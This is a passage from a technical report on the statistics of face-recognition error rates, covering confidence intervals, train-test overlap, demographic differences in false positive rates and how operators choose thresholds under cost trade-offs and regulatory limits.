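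The value of 2.7 million depends on the network as well as the benchmark, because another network would confuse different people and have a different covariance. That covariance would have to be very low for the value to reach 10 million, since even 6.2 million fully independent pairs of people would be too few to satisfy the rule of ten.

### Intervals that allow for shared people

The textbook confidence interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails at low error rates. If a test finds no false positives, the interval has zero width and appears to prove that the FPR is exactly 0. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, calculated with the effective number of comparisons instead of the nominal one. Writing p for the measured FPR and N for N_eff, the limits are

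[pN + z²/2 ± z × √(N × p(1 − p) + z²/4)] / (N + z²)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. They never let N fall below half the number of people, which keeps the formula usable when there are no errors from which to estimate a variance.

When the measured FPR on IJB-C is 1 in a million, the interval for the true FPR is 0.6 to 1.6 in a million based on the nominal 15.6 million comparisons. Based on the 2.7 million effective comparisons, it is 0.3 to 3.1 in a million. A threshold chosen for an FPR of 1 in a million on this benchmark could therefore let through three times as many strangers as intended, even if new users and images were just like those in the benchmark.

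The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no variance formula, but it works only if it resamples people in the right way. Fogliato and colleagues compare several versions:

- The subsets bootstrap draws people at random, with repeats, and takes every comparison that involves each person drawn. This resamples only one side of each pair. It captures about a quarter of the covariance term, so where that term dominates, the interval is about half as wide as it should be.
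- The vertex bootstrap keeps only comparisons between people it has drawn. If it draws one person twice and another three times, their comparison counts six times.
- The double-or-nothing bootstrap gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 at random, and weights each comparison by the product of the two people's weights.

The last two give the right variance in large tests. To check small ones, Fogliato and colleagues generated artificial data for 50 people with five images each, repeated this up to 1,000 times, and counted how often each 95% interval contained the true rate. Only the adjusted Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time throughout. Intervals that treated comparisons as independent became less reliable as the number of people grew, because the covariance term they ignored mattered more. In one illustration, two algorithms had the same true FPR, but the subsets bootstrap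 and the unadjusted Wilson interval would have led a reader to conclude that one was worse.

Fogliato and colleagues then drew groups of 50 people from MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 mugshots. The adjusted Wilson interval again did better than the bootstraps at an FPR of 1 in 10,000, though in some settings it contained the true rate less often than it should have. They suggest that mugshots taken on the same day may share a camera and lighting, which would make even different people's images dependent. Their lowest FPR, 1 in 10,000, is a hundred times higher than 1 in a million, but their test was also much smaller. Fifty people with five images each give 30,625 different-person comparisons, so only about three false positives are expected at that rate, a shortage similar to the one in IJB-C.

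A confidence interval for the TPR at a fixed FPR has to include the uncertainty in the threshold. Dai and colleagues do this by resampling people 2,000 times and finding a new threshold each time before counting the misses. Keeping the original threshold would make the interval too narrow, especially at the lowest FPRs.

### Can a test guarantee a threshold?

Operators would like to go further and choose a threshold that is sure to keep the FPR below a target. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, proves a limit on this. Suppose a "hub", much like a wolf, scores highly against a fraction ρ of the population. A developer sets a threshold using m people, by a method that keeps the average FPR at or below α in every population that might contain such hubs. If no hub happens to be among the m people, then

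chance that the threshold is as low as the hub's score ≤ (m + 2)α / (2ρ)

A hub who was absent from the test may still turn up later, so a method that guarantees the FPR has to allow for one. With 10,000 people, a target of 1 in a million and hubs who match a tenth of the population, the test has at most a 5% chance of including a hub. When it includes none, the threshold has to be above a hub's score, which may be high enough to reject many rightful users. This problem remains even though 10,000 people form 50 million pairs.

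This is a worst case, and Khazem's experiments covered everyday objects, birds, cars, clothing, products and landmarks, but not faces. The usual method, which sets the threshold from the ranked scores of all pairs, produced FPRs up to 2.87 times the target. A more cautious method added a confidence bound but treated the pairs as independent. It was meant to exceed the target in 5% of trials but did so in up to 55%. Nobody knows how close face-recognition networks come to the worst case, but it has the same cause as the lower N_eff for IJB-C: a few individuals who resemble many others.

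Khazem also proposes getting around the limit by comparing both new images with the m stored people before accepting a match. This reveals hubs, because they score highly against many of those people. The guarantee holds on average over possible choices of the m people, and it does not cover impostors who pick a victim they resemble.

### What 62 published results can support

In *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) examined 62 published results, 15 of them for faces, from eight kinds of biometric, including fingerprints, gait and heartbeat signals. For each error rate, they divided the half-width of a 95% interval by the rate. This relative uncertainty was above 30% for 16 of the 62 FPRs and 24 of the miss rates, and above 50% for 11 FPRs and 18 miss rates.

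They also worked out the lowest error rate that each test could measure to within about 6%, which takes roughly 1,000 errors:

comparisons needed ≈ 1,000 / error rate

By this standard, only 23 of the 62 tests could support an FPR of 1 in 1,000, which they say NIST and the European border agency Frontex recommend for authentication. Face tests did better than most, and 11 of the 15 qualified. The other four, two of them on LFW, have only 3,000 different-person pairs each, so they can't support an FPR below about 1 in 3. The limit for IJB-C is about 1 in 16,000.

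A margin of 6% is stricter than most purposes require. Under the rule of 30, LFW could support an FPR of 1 in 100. But Fallahi and colleagues are too lenient in treating all pairs as independent. They checked this assumption by drawing random subsets of comparisons from three face collections, and the results varied about as much as their formula predicted. However, the subsets from each collection came from the same people, so the check showed how results vary with the choice of pairs but not how they would vary with a different group of people. They do acknowledge that their method may go wrong when a few people supply most of the samples.

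Many papers do not give readers enough information to judge these limits. The ISO/IEC standard makes estimated uncertainty an optional part of a test report. Readers also need the number of comparisons, as Ahmed and Imtiaz's data show. At an FPR of 1 in 10,000, the 2 million different-person pairs in their face test would produce about 200 false positives, while the roughly 14,000 in their fingerprint test would produce one or two.

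### When the network has already seen the people in the test

A larger test cannot correct for a biased choice of people. Developers train networks on photographs of celebrities collected from the web, and many benchmarks contain the same celebrities. A network learns to distinguish the people in its training set, so it may do better on them than on other people. Dai and colleagues report that earlier research found an effect of at most about one percentage point of accuracy on LFW-style tests, but they measured a far larger effect at low FPRs.

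They first checked which people appear in both the test sets and the training set, WebFace42M, which contains about 2 million people. For each person in a test set, they searched WebFace42M for the closest face, using a separate network trained on other data. With 2 million candidates, even someone who is absent will have a fairly close match. To measure how close, they searched for 4,000 people who were in WebFace42M, hiding each person's own entry. Only 0.1% of these searches found a match scoring above 0.52, so they treated anyone in a test set with a higher score as present in the training data.

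The check flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C, although WebFace42M's creators said they had removed overlaps with it. An annotator looked at 100 of the flagged cases and could judge 58, of which 40 showed the same person. After weighting, this suggests that about 10% of the people in IJB-C are also in the training set. In MS1MV3, another web collection, the check flagged 82,783 of 93,431 people, or 88.6%.

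MS1MV3 therefore allowed a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar faces. Dai and colleagues took a large network trained on WebFace42M and, without changing it, tested it first on everyone in MS1MV3 and then on only the 10,102 people left after removing the flagged ones and merging duplicates. They found the threshold for each FPR separately in each group.

| FPR | Miss rate, everyone | Miss rate, unfamiliar people only (95% interval) | Increase |
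|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% (1.5% to 1.9%) | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% (3.8% to 5.6%) | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% (15.8% to 23.8%) | 13.9 times |

Part of the increase arises because the network misses more same-person pairs when it has not seen the person before. At the thresholds set on everyone, the miss rates for unfamiliar people were 1.53%, 2.40% and 4.72%, each a little over three times as high. The rest comes from the threshold, and this part grows as the FPR falls.

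Training pushes apart the most similar people in the training set, which removes the highest different-person scores and leaves the others almost unchanged. Among familiar people, 99.9% of different-person scores were below 0.149, and among unfamiliar people 99.9% were below 0.150. But the score that one different-person pair in a million exceeds was 0.31 for familiar people and 0.53 for unfamiliar people. The threshold for an FPR of 1 in 10,000 was therefore nearly the same for everyone (0.195) as for unfamiliar people alone (0.205), while the threshold for 1 in a million was 0.339 for everyone and 0.527 for unfamiliar people.

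An operator who took the threshold of 0.339 from the contaminated test, intending an FPR of 1 in a million, would get nearly ten times that rate for new people. At that threshold the network missed 4.72% of unfamiliar same-person pairs, only slightly more than the 4.49% it missed at the threshold for a true FPR of 1 in 100,000, so the two thresholds must be close together.

Because the second group was much smaller, Dai and colleagues also drew 20 random groups of that size from the whole collection. At an FPR of 1 in a million, these random groups had miss rates between 1.24% and 1.87%, so the smaller size does not explain a miss rate of 19%.

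The random groups do not rule out the possibility that the remaining people are harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to training. People pass the check if their photographs match nothing in the training set, which can also happen to someone who is in the training set but has poor photographs. A stronger experiment would train one network with a group of people and another without them, then test both on that group. Dai and colleagues did no retraining, and they describe their result as a bias in reported figures, not as the effect of training on those people.

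Other limits affect the exact numbers more than the direction of the result. The 10,102 people form 51 million pairs, which would give an expected 51 false positives at a rate of 1 in a million if the pairs were independent. If the effective share were the same as in IJB-C, those 51 would be worth about 22 independent false positives, enough for the rule of ten but not the rule of 30. All the networks tested were trained on WebFace42M or similar data, and one annotator did the visual check. WebFace42M is no longer available from its official site, which makes the work hard to repeat.

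The bias can also exaggerate one network's lead over another. Dai and colleagues tested a smaller public network, trained on 600,000 of the people in WebFace. At a false positive rate of 1 in a million, it missed 4.43% of matching pairs when tested on everyone, 3.2 times as many as the large network. On unfamiliar people it missed 29.06%, only 1.5 times as many.

### One person under two names

Labelling errors can distort the curve in the opposite direction. If one person is listed under two names, comparisons between their photos are counted as different-person comparisons but get very high scores. At very low FPRs, a few such errors are enough to distort the curve, and Mansfield and Wayman warned in 2002 that errors made while collecting data "may easily exceed those of the biometric device".

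MS1MV3 contains some images that appear under two names. Comparing the two copies counts as a different-person comparison but gives a score of exactly 1. Dai and colleagues used up to four photographs of each person, which gave about 69 billion different-person comparisons. At an FPR of 1 in 100 million, only about 690 of these can exceed the threshold. Their search for duplicates linked 2,357 pairs of names, more than enough to account for all 690. The threshold therefore rose to 1, the score of two identical images, and the measured miss rate was 99.99%. After they merged the duplicates, the miss rate fell to 33.54%. At an FPR of 1 in 10 million it fell from 72.11% to 3.61%, but at 1 in a million it fell only from 1.38% to 1.24%.

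Duplicates raise the threshold and training overlap lowers it, so each can partly hide the other's effect. When Dai and colleagues removed the familiar people but left the duplicates in, the threshold at a false positive rate of 1 in a million jumped to 0.81, which reflected labelling errors and not the network's accuracy.

Merging can also introduce errors. Dai and colleagues treated two names as one person if their images scored above 0.70, but identical twins can score that high too. Merging removes every different-person score above 0.70, so a threshold that should be near or above that value will come out too low. They mark such results as unreliable, including the 33.54%, whose threshold was 0.67.

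### Measuring rates below 1 in a million

To measure lower rates without overlap between the people in the training and test data, Dai and colleagues reversed the usual procedure. They took a public ArcFace network trained only on MS1MV3, removed from WebFace42M everyone they could find in MS1MV3, and tested the network on the remaining people. A sample of 150,000 of these people gives 11.2 billion pairs, about eleven times what the rule of ten requires at an FPR of 1 in 100 million, if each pair of people counts as independent. The network missed 18.52% of same-person pairs at an FPR of 1 in a million, 27.71% at 1 in 10 million and 45.36% at 1 in 100 million. The method cannot test networks trained on WebFace42M, so it cannot be used to rank current systems.

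Computer-generated faces would avoid overlap altogether, but they were a poor substitute for real ones. At an FPR of 1 in a million, the same network missed 66.12% of same-person pairs in a set of about 99,000 artificial people, 3.6 times the share it missed with real people.

The choice of photographs mattered even more. The 18.52% miss rate came from using four randomly chosen photographs of each person. With the first four in each person's file, which tend to look more alike, the miss rate was 0.85%.

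## Does a threshold keep its false positive rate when the people or the images change?

An operator sets one threshold, which the software applies to everybody, so the false positive rate (FPR) depends on who is compared. Measuring it on faces from the network's training data can make it look misleadingly low, as with Dai and colleagues' threshold of 0.339. The FPR also varies with the sex, age and ancestry of the people in the pairs, in some cases by a factor of more than 200.

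### Two groups with the same ROC curve

Suppose a system serves two groups of people. In group 1, different-person scores have a mean of 0 and same-person scores a mean of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example. In group 2, every score is 1 higher, so the means are 1 and 6. This could happen if the developer trained the network mostly on faces like those in group 1, and the network therefore places group 2's faces closer together.

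Adding 1 to every score in group 2 leaves their order unchanged. The two groups therefore have exactly the same ROC curve, the same AUC and the same equal error rate. But if the scores are higher by δ, then

FPR₂(t) = FPR₁(t − δ) and TPR₂(t) = TPR₁(t − δ)

so at any threshold t, group 2 is at the point on the curve that group 1 would reach at the lower threshold t − δ. With δ = 1, the rates are:

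| Threshold | FPR, group 1 | FPR, group 2 | Miss rate, group 1 | Miss rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 305 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 4.75 | 1 in a million | 1 in 11,000 | 40% | 11% |

The same shift matters more at stricter thresholds. Group 2's FPR is 9 times group 1's at the lowest threshold in the table and 87 times at the highest, because a bell curve shrinks by a larger factor with each step further into its tail. But group 2 also has fewer misses. People in group 2 would find their phones easier to unlock, although strangers from the same group would too. With a watchlist camera on a street, people in group 2 would get no such benefit and would be stopped by mistake more often.

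The overall FPR depends on who uses the system. At a threshold of 3.72, it is 1 in 2,400 if a tenth of the different-person pairs come from group 2 and the rest from group 1, but 1 in 340 if nine-tenths come from group 2.

### Four matchers on one set of mugshots

Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) found this kind of shift in real scores in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*. They used 42,620 mugshots of 10,350 African-American people and 10,611 mugshots of 2,769 white people from the MORPH collection. They compared the images using two commercial matchers and two public neural networks, VGG and ResNet.

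With all four matchers, African-American people had higher scores than white people for both different-person and same-person pairs. They therefore had a higher FPR and a lower miss rate at a fixed threshold in the range that operators use. The ROC curves did not show this consistent pattern. They were better for white people with one commercial matcher and VGG, and better for African-American people with the other commercial matcher and ResNet. Someone who saw only ResNet's curves would conclude that African-American people had the advantage, although they would have had more false positives at any one threshold.

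The curves disagree because a reader who compares two groups at an FPR of 1 in 10,000 is in effect using a different threshold for each group. Which group has the higher TPR then depends on whether the thresholds differ by more or less than the groups' same-person scores do. An operator who uses one threshold for everyone never makes that comparison. Krishnapriya and colleagues conclude that ROC curves, which suit comparing several algorithms on the same data, are the wrong tool for comparing groups.

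A separate curve for each group is still useful, because it shows how well an algorithm could distinguish the people in that group if the group had its own threshold. ResNet did about equally well within each group, with a d′ (the distance between the mean scores for same-person and different-person pairs, in standard deviations) of 6.69 for African-American people and 6.59 for white people. Realigning its scores was therefore more important than improving its accuracy. If the curve for one group were much worse, realigning the scores would not be enough.

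Marking thresholds on each group's ROC curve shows both how accurate the matcher is for that group and which threshold gives a chosen FPR. Albiero, Bowyer and colleagues did this for three age groups in MORPH in *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019). At an FPR of 1 in 10,000, ArcFace's TPR was nearly equal across the groups, at 99.89% for people aged 16 to 29 and 99.95% for both older groups. But people aged 50 to 70 needed a higher threshold to reach that FPR, so they would have had more false positives at a common threshold.

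### NIST's results from 2019 to 2022

In December 2019, NIST published a large study of how error rates differ between demographic groups. False positive rates differed by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. False positive rates tended to be higher for women, for people from East Asia and Africa, and for the oldest and youngest people, although NIST later pointed out that some Chinese algorithms had higher rates for Europeans.

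In *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued that critics of the technology had misread the study. It examined the 17 most accurate verification algorithms at thresholds that gave white men an FPR of 0.01%. More than half of the algorithms had an FPR of 0.03% or lower for Black men, Asian men and white women. A threefold difference at that level would hardly matter for unlocking a phone. But the analysis leaves out Black and Asian women, and even small rates add up over the thousands of comparisons in a large search.

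ITIF also noticed that which group has the higher FPR can depend on the threshold. At least six of the most accurate search algorithms had a higher FPR for Black men than for white men at one threshold and a lower one at another. This happens when the groups' scores differ in spread as well as in average. If group 2's different-person scores had a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of only 0.7, its FPR would be higher than group 1's at thresholds below 3.33 and lower at thresholds above it. A claim that an algorithm is fair or unfair should therefore include the threshold.

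NIST's next report, in 2022, was mainly about how to summarise such differences. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that developers had reduced the differences, but that it was hard to measure by how much. The identity-verification company Verihubs quotes an example from the report in which the same threshold gave an FPR of 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over.

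### The latest results by group

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives results for many one-to-one algorithms. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm, at which the overall FPR is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then measures the FPR on pairs of good frontal portraits that show two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

A NIST presentation updated in December 2025 shows the results of applying one threshold to different groups. The algorithm is a March 2023 one from the company Innovatrics, and Grother was still using it as the main example in June 2026. Both people in each pair belong to the named group.

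| Group, by country of birth | FPR at the same threshold |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Indian men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexican men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnamese men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghanaian men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 1,550 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

A second chart in the same presentation gives a rate of 1 in 16,000 for young Polish men, so the figures are not exact. Even so, the rate for Nigerian women over 65 is more than 200 times as high. Every rate in the table is also above the overall rate of 1 in 33,000, probably because the overall rate includes many pairs of people from different groups, who are easy to tell apart.

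NIST's one-to-many test searches a gallery of about 350,000 people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for East European women who are not in the gallery returns a false match. At that threshold, one algorithm returned a false match in about 1 in 1,300 such searches for East European men and 1 in 16 for East Asian women, about 80 times the rate for East European men.

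One algorithm had an FPIR about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, while another kept every group within three times the rate for East European women. Some of the difference between groups comes from the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women. A search has more chances of a false match when the gallery holds more people from the same group. Dividing each FPIR by the number of women from that group reduces the factor of 200 to about 60. The gallery holds only 10,675 West African women, so an FPIR 19 times that of East European women implies an FPR about 50 times as high.

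The general formula adds up the contributions of all the groups in the gallery:

FPIRᵢ ≈ Σⱼ nⱼ × FPRᵢⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of enrolled people from group j, and FPRᵢⱼ is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group j. This approximation has the same limits as N × FPR for a single group.

NIST gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FPR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. Among people who are not enrolled, about 18% of searches for women return a false match, compared with 0.8% of searches for men, even though the gallery contains fewer women. If the operator searches for as many women as men, the average FPR over all comparisons is almost exactly 1 in a million. An operator who knew only that average would expect false matches in about 10% of searches for either sex.

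### Random strangers, similar strangers and twins

The ROC curve depends on which different-person pairs the tester chooses, even when the algorithm and the photographs stay the same. If the tester replaces random pairs with pairs of similar people, the FPR at each threshold rises, but the TPR doesn't change because the same-person scores are the same. Every point on the curve moves to the right, so the measured TPR is lower at any fixed FPR.

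At a fixed threshold, the Innovatrics algorithm's false positive rate varied widely with the countries the two people came from. It falsely matched two young men from Ghana in about 1 in 1,550 comparisons. When it compared young Ghanaian men with young men from other countries, the rate was about 1 in 2,400 for Nigeria, 1 in 4,600 for Haiti and 1 in a million for Poland, the lowest value on the chart. The figure for Haiti suggests that ancestry matters more than the country itself. Age also matters. Albiero and colleagues found that, among young and middle-aged people, two strangers score higher on average if they are close in age.

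To show these effects, NIST (2019) first restricted the pairs to people of the same sex and national origin, and then also to the same age group. Few random pairs are that similar. Five regions, five age groups and two sexes make 50 groups, and if the groups are all the same size, only about one random pair in 50 matches on all three. If only those pairs produced false positives, the FPR measured on random pairs would be a fiftieth of the FPR for matching pairs.

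The better kind of test depends on the use. People who borrow passports choose ones belonging to people who look like them, so matched pairs are the better guide for a passport gate. A watchlist camera's false alarms depend on the mix of people on the list and in the street.

Twins are harder still. The NIST test with identical twins also included fraternal ones, who share about half their genes. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Verification Accuracy on Distinguishing Twins*, set the thresholds on ordinary mugshots of unrelated people and report these results for five of the most accurate algorithms:

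| Pairs of different people | FPR |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins, one male and one female | 3% to 16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Identical twins | over 99% |

At these thresholds, the algorithms correctly matched about 99.8% of same-person mugshot pairs. For identical twins, the FPR and TPR are therefore both above 99%, which is almost on the ROC plot's line for random guessing. The few identical twins whom the algorithms told apart had different face shapes or were wearing hats. Twins in older age groups had lower similarity scores, but these were still above the threshold. Algorithms that did better on mugshots were no better at telling twins apart, so general improvements in accuracy have not solved the problem.

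Apple states a false match rate for Face ID but warns that the probability is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. About 3% of babies born in the United States are twins, triplets or other multiples.

### Poor photographs and similar faces

Bad photographs mostly cause misses, because they lower the scores of same-person pairs. NIST gives two ways this can affect some groups more than others. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. False positives come mainly from faces that are similar, and they occur even in excellent photographs.

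Krishnapriya and colleagues tested the role of image quality by using software to check photographs against the international guidelines for passport pictures. Just over 48% of the African-American images passed, compared with just over 57% of the white ones, and brightness seemed to account for much of the difference. When they kept only the images that passed, accuracy improved for both groups, mainly because there were fewer very low same-person scores. Photo quality did not explain the difference between the groups' different-person scores.

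Changes in people's faces cause misses, as does poor image quality. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, searching 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose enrolled photograph had been taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens.

Poor image quality can also raise the FPR. Very small faces and turned heads do so, and reflections or glasses can do the same with particular algorithms. Critics have faulted NIST for testing on better images than real cameras produce. NIST replies that the differences in FPR appear even in good images, so poor quality cannot be the cause. That answers the point about cause, but not how large the differences are in images from street cameras. Poor photographs may make them larger or smaller depending on the algorithm, and NIST says nobody has fully worked this out yet.

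NIST favours the explanation that FPR differs between groups because developers have too few training images of some groups and do not train their networks to equalise the rates. The low false positive rates of some Chinese algorithms on Chinese faces support this. But adding more images of the affected group may not be enough. Albiero and colleagues trained networks on sets balanced by age, and accuracy was still lower for older people. When they gave existing networks extra training on older faces, accuracy for older people fell. Their study covered age and networks from 2019 or earlier, so it does not rule out better results for ancestry or with newer methods.

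### What operators can do about it

To compare the drawbacks of different threshold policies in the two-group example, suppose the operator wants an FPR of 1 in 10,000 and both groups use the system equally often.

| Policy | FPR, group 1 | FPR, group 2 | Miss rate, group 1 | Miss rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, set on group 1 (3.72) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 305 | 10% | 1.1% |
| One threshold, set on the average (4.54) | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 5,100 | 32% | 7% |
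| One threshold, set on group 2 (4.72) | 1 in 840,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 10% |
| A threshold for each group (3.72 and 4.72) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10% |

NIST recommends setting the threshold on the group with the highest FPR. This keeps the FPR of every tested group at or below the target, and the operator doesn't need to know which group the person in front of the camera belongs to. It also causes more misses in every group, and in this example most of the extra misses are in group 1. With good photographs the increase can be small. The VisionLabs algorithm's miss rate on visa photographs rose only from 0.07% to 0.36% when the FPR dropped a hundredfold. With poor images the increase would be much larger. The operator also has to know which group has the highest FPR, and an untested group could have an even higher one.

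Separate thresholds give the best figures in the table. A single threshold set on the average misses 20% of same-person pairs overall, twice as many as separate thresholds do at the same overall FPR. But separate thresholds require knowing each person's group, which usually can't be determined reliably from a camera image. A passport gate could read age and sex from the passport, but not ancestry. Software that guessed ancestry from the face would make mistakes, and an impostor might benefit from being put in the group with the lower threshold. Many people would also object to a machine that applies different rules according to race. Even if each person's group were known, the groups' FPRs would be equal only on average, since each ancestry group includes people of every age.

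The developer may also have set the threshold using other people and other cameras, a separate problem that testing on local data addresses. Dutta (2015), in *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality*, compared a vendor's ROC curve with curves measured on three independent sets of frontal images, and tried to predict error rates from the quality of the photographs alone. The predictions worked well when the quality measurements were accurate. They failed mainly because the software did not measure some aspects of quality, which is a good reason to test with the actual camera.

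NIST suggests running large batches of searches offline, because waiting for false positives in normal use would take too long. By the rule of 30, measuring an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 takes about 30,000 searches for people who are not enrolled, so measuring it separately for eight groups takes about 240,000. A police force or an airport may not have that many suitable photographs, and the result may no longer apply once the watchlist or the camera changes.

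Reporting error rates by group at one common threshold gives buyers information that an ROC curve leaves out, though it changes nothing for the people affected. It requires even more data if the groups are small. Under the rule of 30, measuring an FPR of 1 in a million requires at least 7,747 people in each group, or about 390,000 people for NIST's 50 groups.

Summary figures are easier to publish than 50 separate rates, and ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for demographic testing, requires two. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The other is the highest group rate divided by the geometric mean of all the group rates. For the five groups of young men in the Innovatrics table, this ratio is only 2.3, although the highest rate is 15 times the lowest. A ratio also doesn't show how high the rates are, because it would be the same if every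 group's FPR were a hundred times higher. Buyers therefore need the rates themselves, measured at the threshold they intend to use.

Grother also advises avoiding algorithms whose false positive rates vary widely between groups, and asking developers to fix them. Where a suitable algorithm exists, this is the most attractive remedy, because the operator does not have to accept more misses or sort people into groups. The algorithm that kept every group within three times the rate for East European women shows that large differences are not inevitable.

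## How do operators choose a threshold, and what do they give up?

The threshold policies for the two-group example all started from a target FPR of 1 in 10,000. An operator can calculate such a target from the ROC curve, how rare same-person comparisons are, and how much harm each type of error does. Few people can quantify that harm, so governments and industry bodies often set a limit instead. Police searching photo databases may use no threshold and review the top candidates by eye.

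### Weighing the two errors

Let π be the share of comparisons that involve the same person, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a miss. The average cost of a comparison at threshold t is

cost(t) = (1 − π) × c_FP × FPR(t) + π × c_FN × (1 − TPR(t))

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the FPR by a small amount ΔFPR and the TPR by ΔTPR. False positives then cost (1 − π) × c_FP × ΔFPR more, and misses cost π × c_FN × ΔTPR less. The operator gains by lowering the threshold until the two amounts are equal, which happens where

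ΔTPR / ΔFPR = (1 − π)c_FP / (π c_FN)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. On a smooth curve that bulges towards the top left, exactly one point has the required slope, and operating there minimizes the expected cost. The required slope is steeper when targets are rarer or false positives are more costly, which moves this point towards the low-FPR end. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the operator doesn't have to express either in money.

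System A from the AUC comparison had normal scores with μ = 4 and σ = 1. Its slope at threshold z is the ratio of two bell curves, which simplifies to e^(4z − 8). Setting this equal to the slope S that the costs call for gives

z = 2 + ln(S) / 4

Suppose one comparison in 5,000 involves the same person, so that (1 − π)/π is 4,999.

| Cost of a miss, in false positives | Slope S | Threshold z | FPR | TPR |
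|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,999 | 4.13 | 1.8 in 100,000 | 45% |
| 10 | 500 | 3.55 | 1.9 in 10,000 | 67% |
| 100 | 50 | 2.98 | 0.15% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.40 | 0.8% | 94% |

A million comparisons would include 200 same-person pairs. If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, the best threshold produces 18 false positives and 110 misses, or 128 errors in total. The threshold of 2.98 would produce 1,450 false positives and 31 misses. That is a good choice if each miss is as bad as 100 false positives. If the two errors are equally bad, it is far worse than switching the system off, which would cause only the 200 misses.

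A low FPR is therefore the right choice only when same-person comparisons are rare or false alarms are much more harmful than misses. If half of all comparisons involved the same person and the two errors were equally harmful, the slope would be 1 and system A should run at an FPR of 2.3%. The watchlist camera compared 50,000 faces with 10,000 entries, and ten listed people walked past, so only one comparison in 50 million involved the same person. If the errors were equally harmful there, system A should run at an FPR of about 1 in 16 billion, where it would recognise fewer than 1% of the listed people. Even if a miss were 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best FPR would be about 1 in 16 million and the TPR only 10%. No threshold would make system A useful for this camera, which needs a more accurate algorithm.

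A test with few scores gives a staircase with no ordinary slope, so the operator compares the cost at each corner. In the fifteen-score example, the steps from (0, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.8) and on to (0.2, 1.0) each gain 0.2 in TPR for 0.1 in FPR, a slope of 2. The best threshold is 0.77 if the costs require a slope above 2 and 0.45 if they require one below 2, so a small change in the assumed costs can move the threshold a long way.

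### Where the rule breaks down

Impostors are rare at a passport gate, so following the rule can seem to mean hardly checking anyone. Lowering the VisionLabs algorithm's false positive rate on visa photographs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raised its miss rate by 0.29 percentage points. Among a million travellers of whom 100 are impostors, the stricter setting would reject about 2,900 more rightful travellers and stop 0.01 more impostors, or about 290,000 extra rejections for each extra impostor stopped.

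This calculation treats the number of impostors as fixed, but a gate that accepted one stranger in ten would soon attract more impostors. Part of a low FPR's value is deterrence, which no ROC curve can measure. The stricter threshold probably also stops more impostors than this calculation suggests, because they pick the passports of people who look like them.

The harm from each kind of error is even harder to estimate. People disagree about how many wrongful street stops are acceptable to find one wanted person, and those who set the threshold are rarely the people officers stop. Many organisations avoid the question by setting a maximum acceptable FPR and choosing the threshold that gives the highest TPR within that limit, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach.

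An operator who fixes a limit on the false positive rate (FPR) still implicitly weighs false positives against misses. If one comparison in 5,000 is between images of the same person, an FPR of 1 in 10,000 minimizes the total harm from system A's errors only if a miss is about five times as harmful as a false positive. An FPR of 1 in a million does so only if a false positive is about twelve times as harmful as a miss. An operator who finds the implied ratio absurd has a reason to reconsider the limit.

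### Limits for phones, borders and online identity checks

The best-known numerical limits apply to verification. The US government's digital identity guidelines, NIST SP 800-63-4, allow an FPR of at most 1 in 10,000 in the identity checks that most government services require. According to Marshalkin, this limit is mandatory, while the accompanying miss rate of under 5% is only recommended. The legal limits for the EU's Entry/Exit System, which records non-EU visitors at the border, are an FPR of 1 in 2,000 and a miss rate below 1%.

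The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes sign-in without passwords, certifies face and fingerprint systems in phones and other devices. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) also cover remote identity checks, in which software compares a selfie with the photo in an identity document.

| Rule | Highest FPR | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63-4, US government services | 1 in 10,000 | 5% (recommended) |
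| EU Entry/Exit System | 1 in 2,000 | 1% |
| FIDO, devices, BioLevels 1 and 2 | 1 in 100 | 7% |
| FIDO, devices, BioLevels 1+ and 2+ | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| FIDO, remote identity checks, Level 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 5% or 7%, depending on how the document photograph is read |

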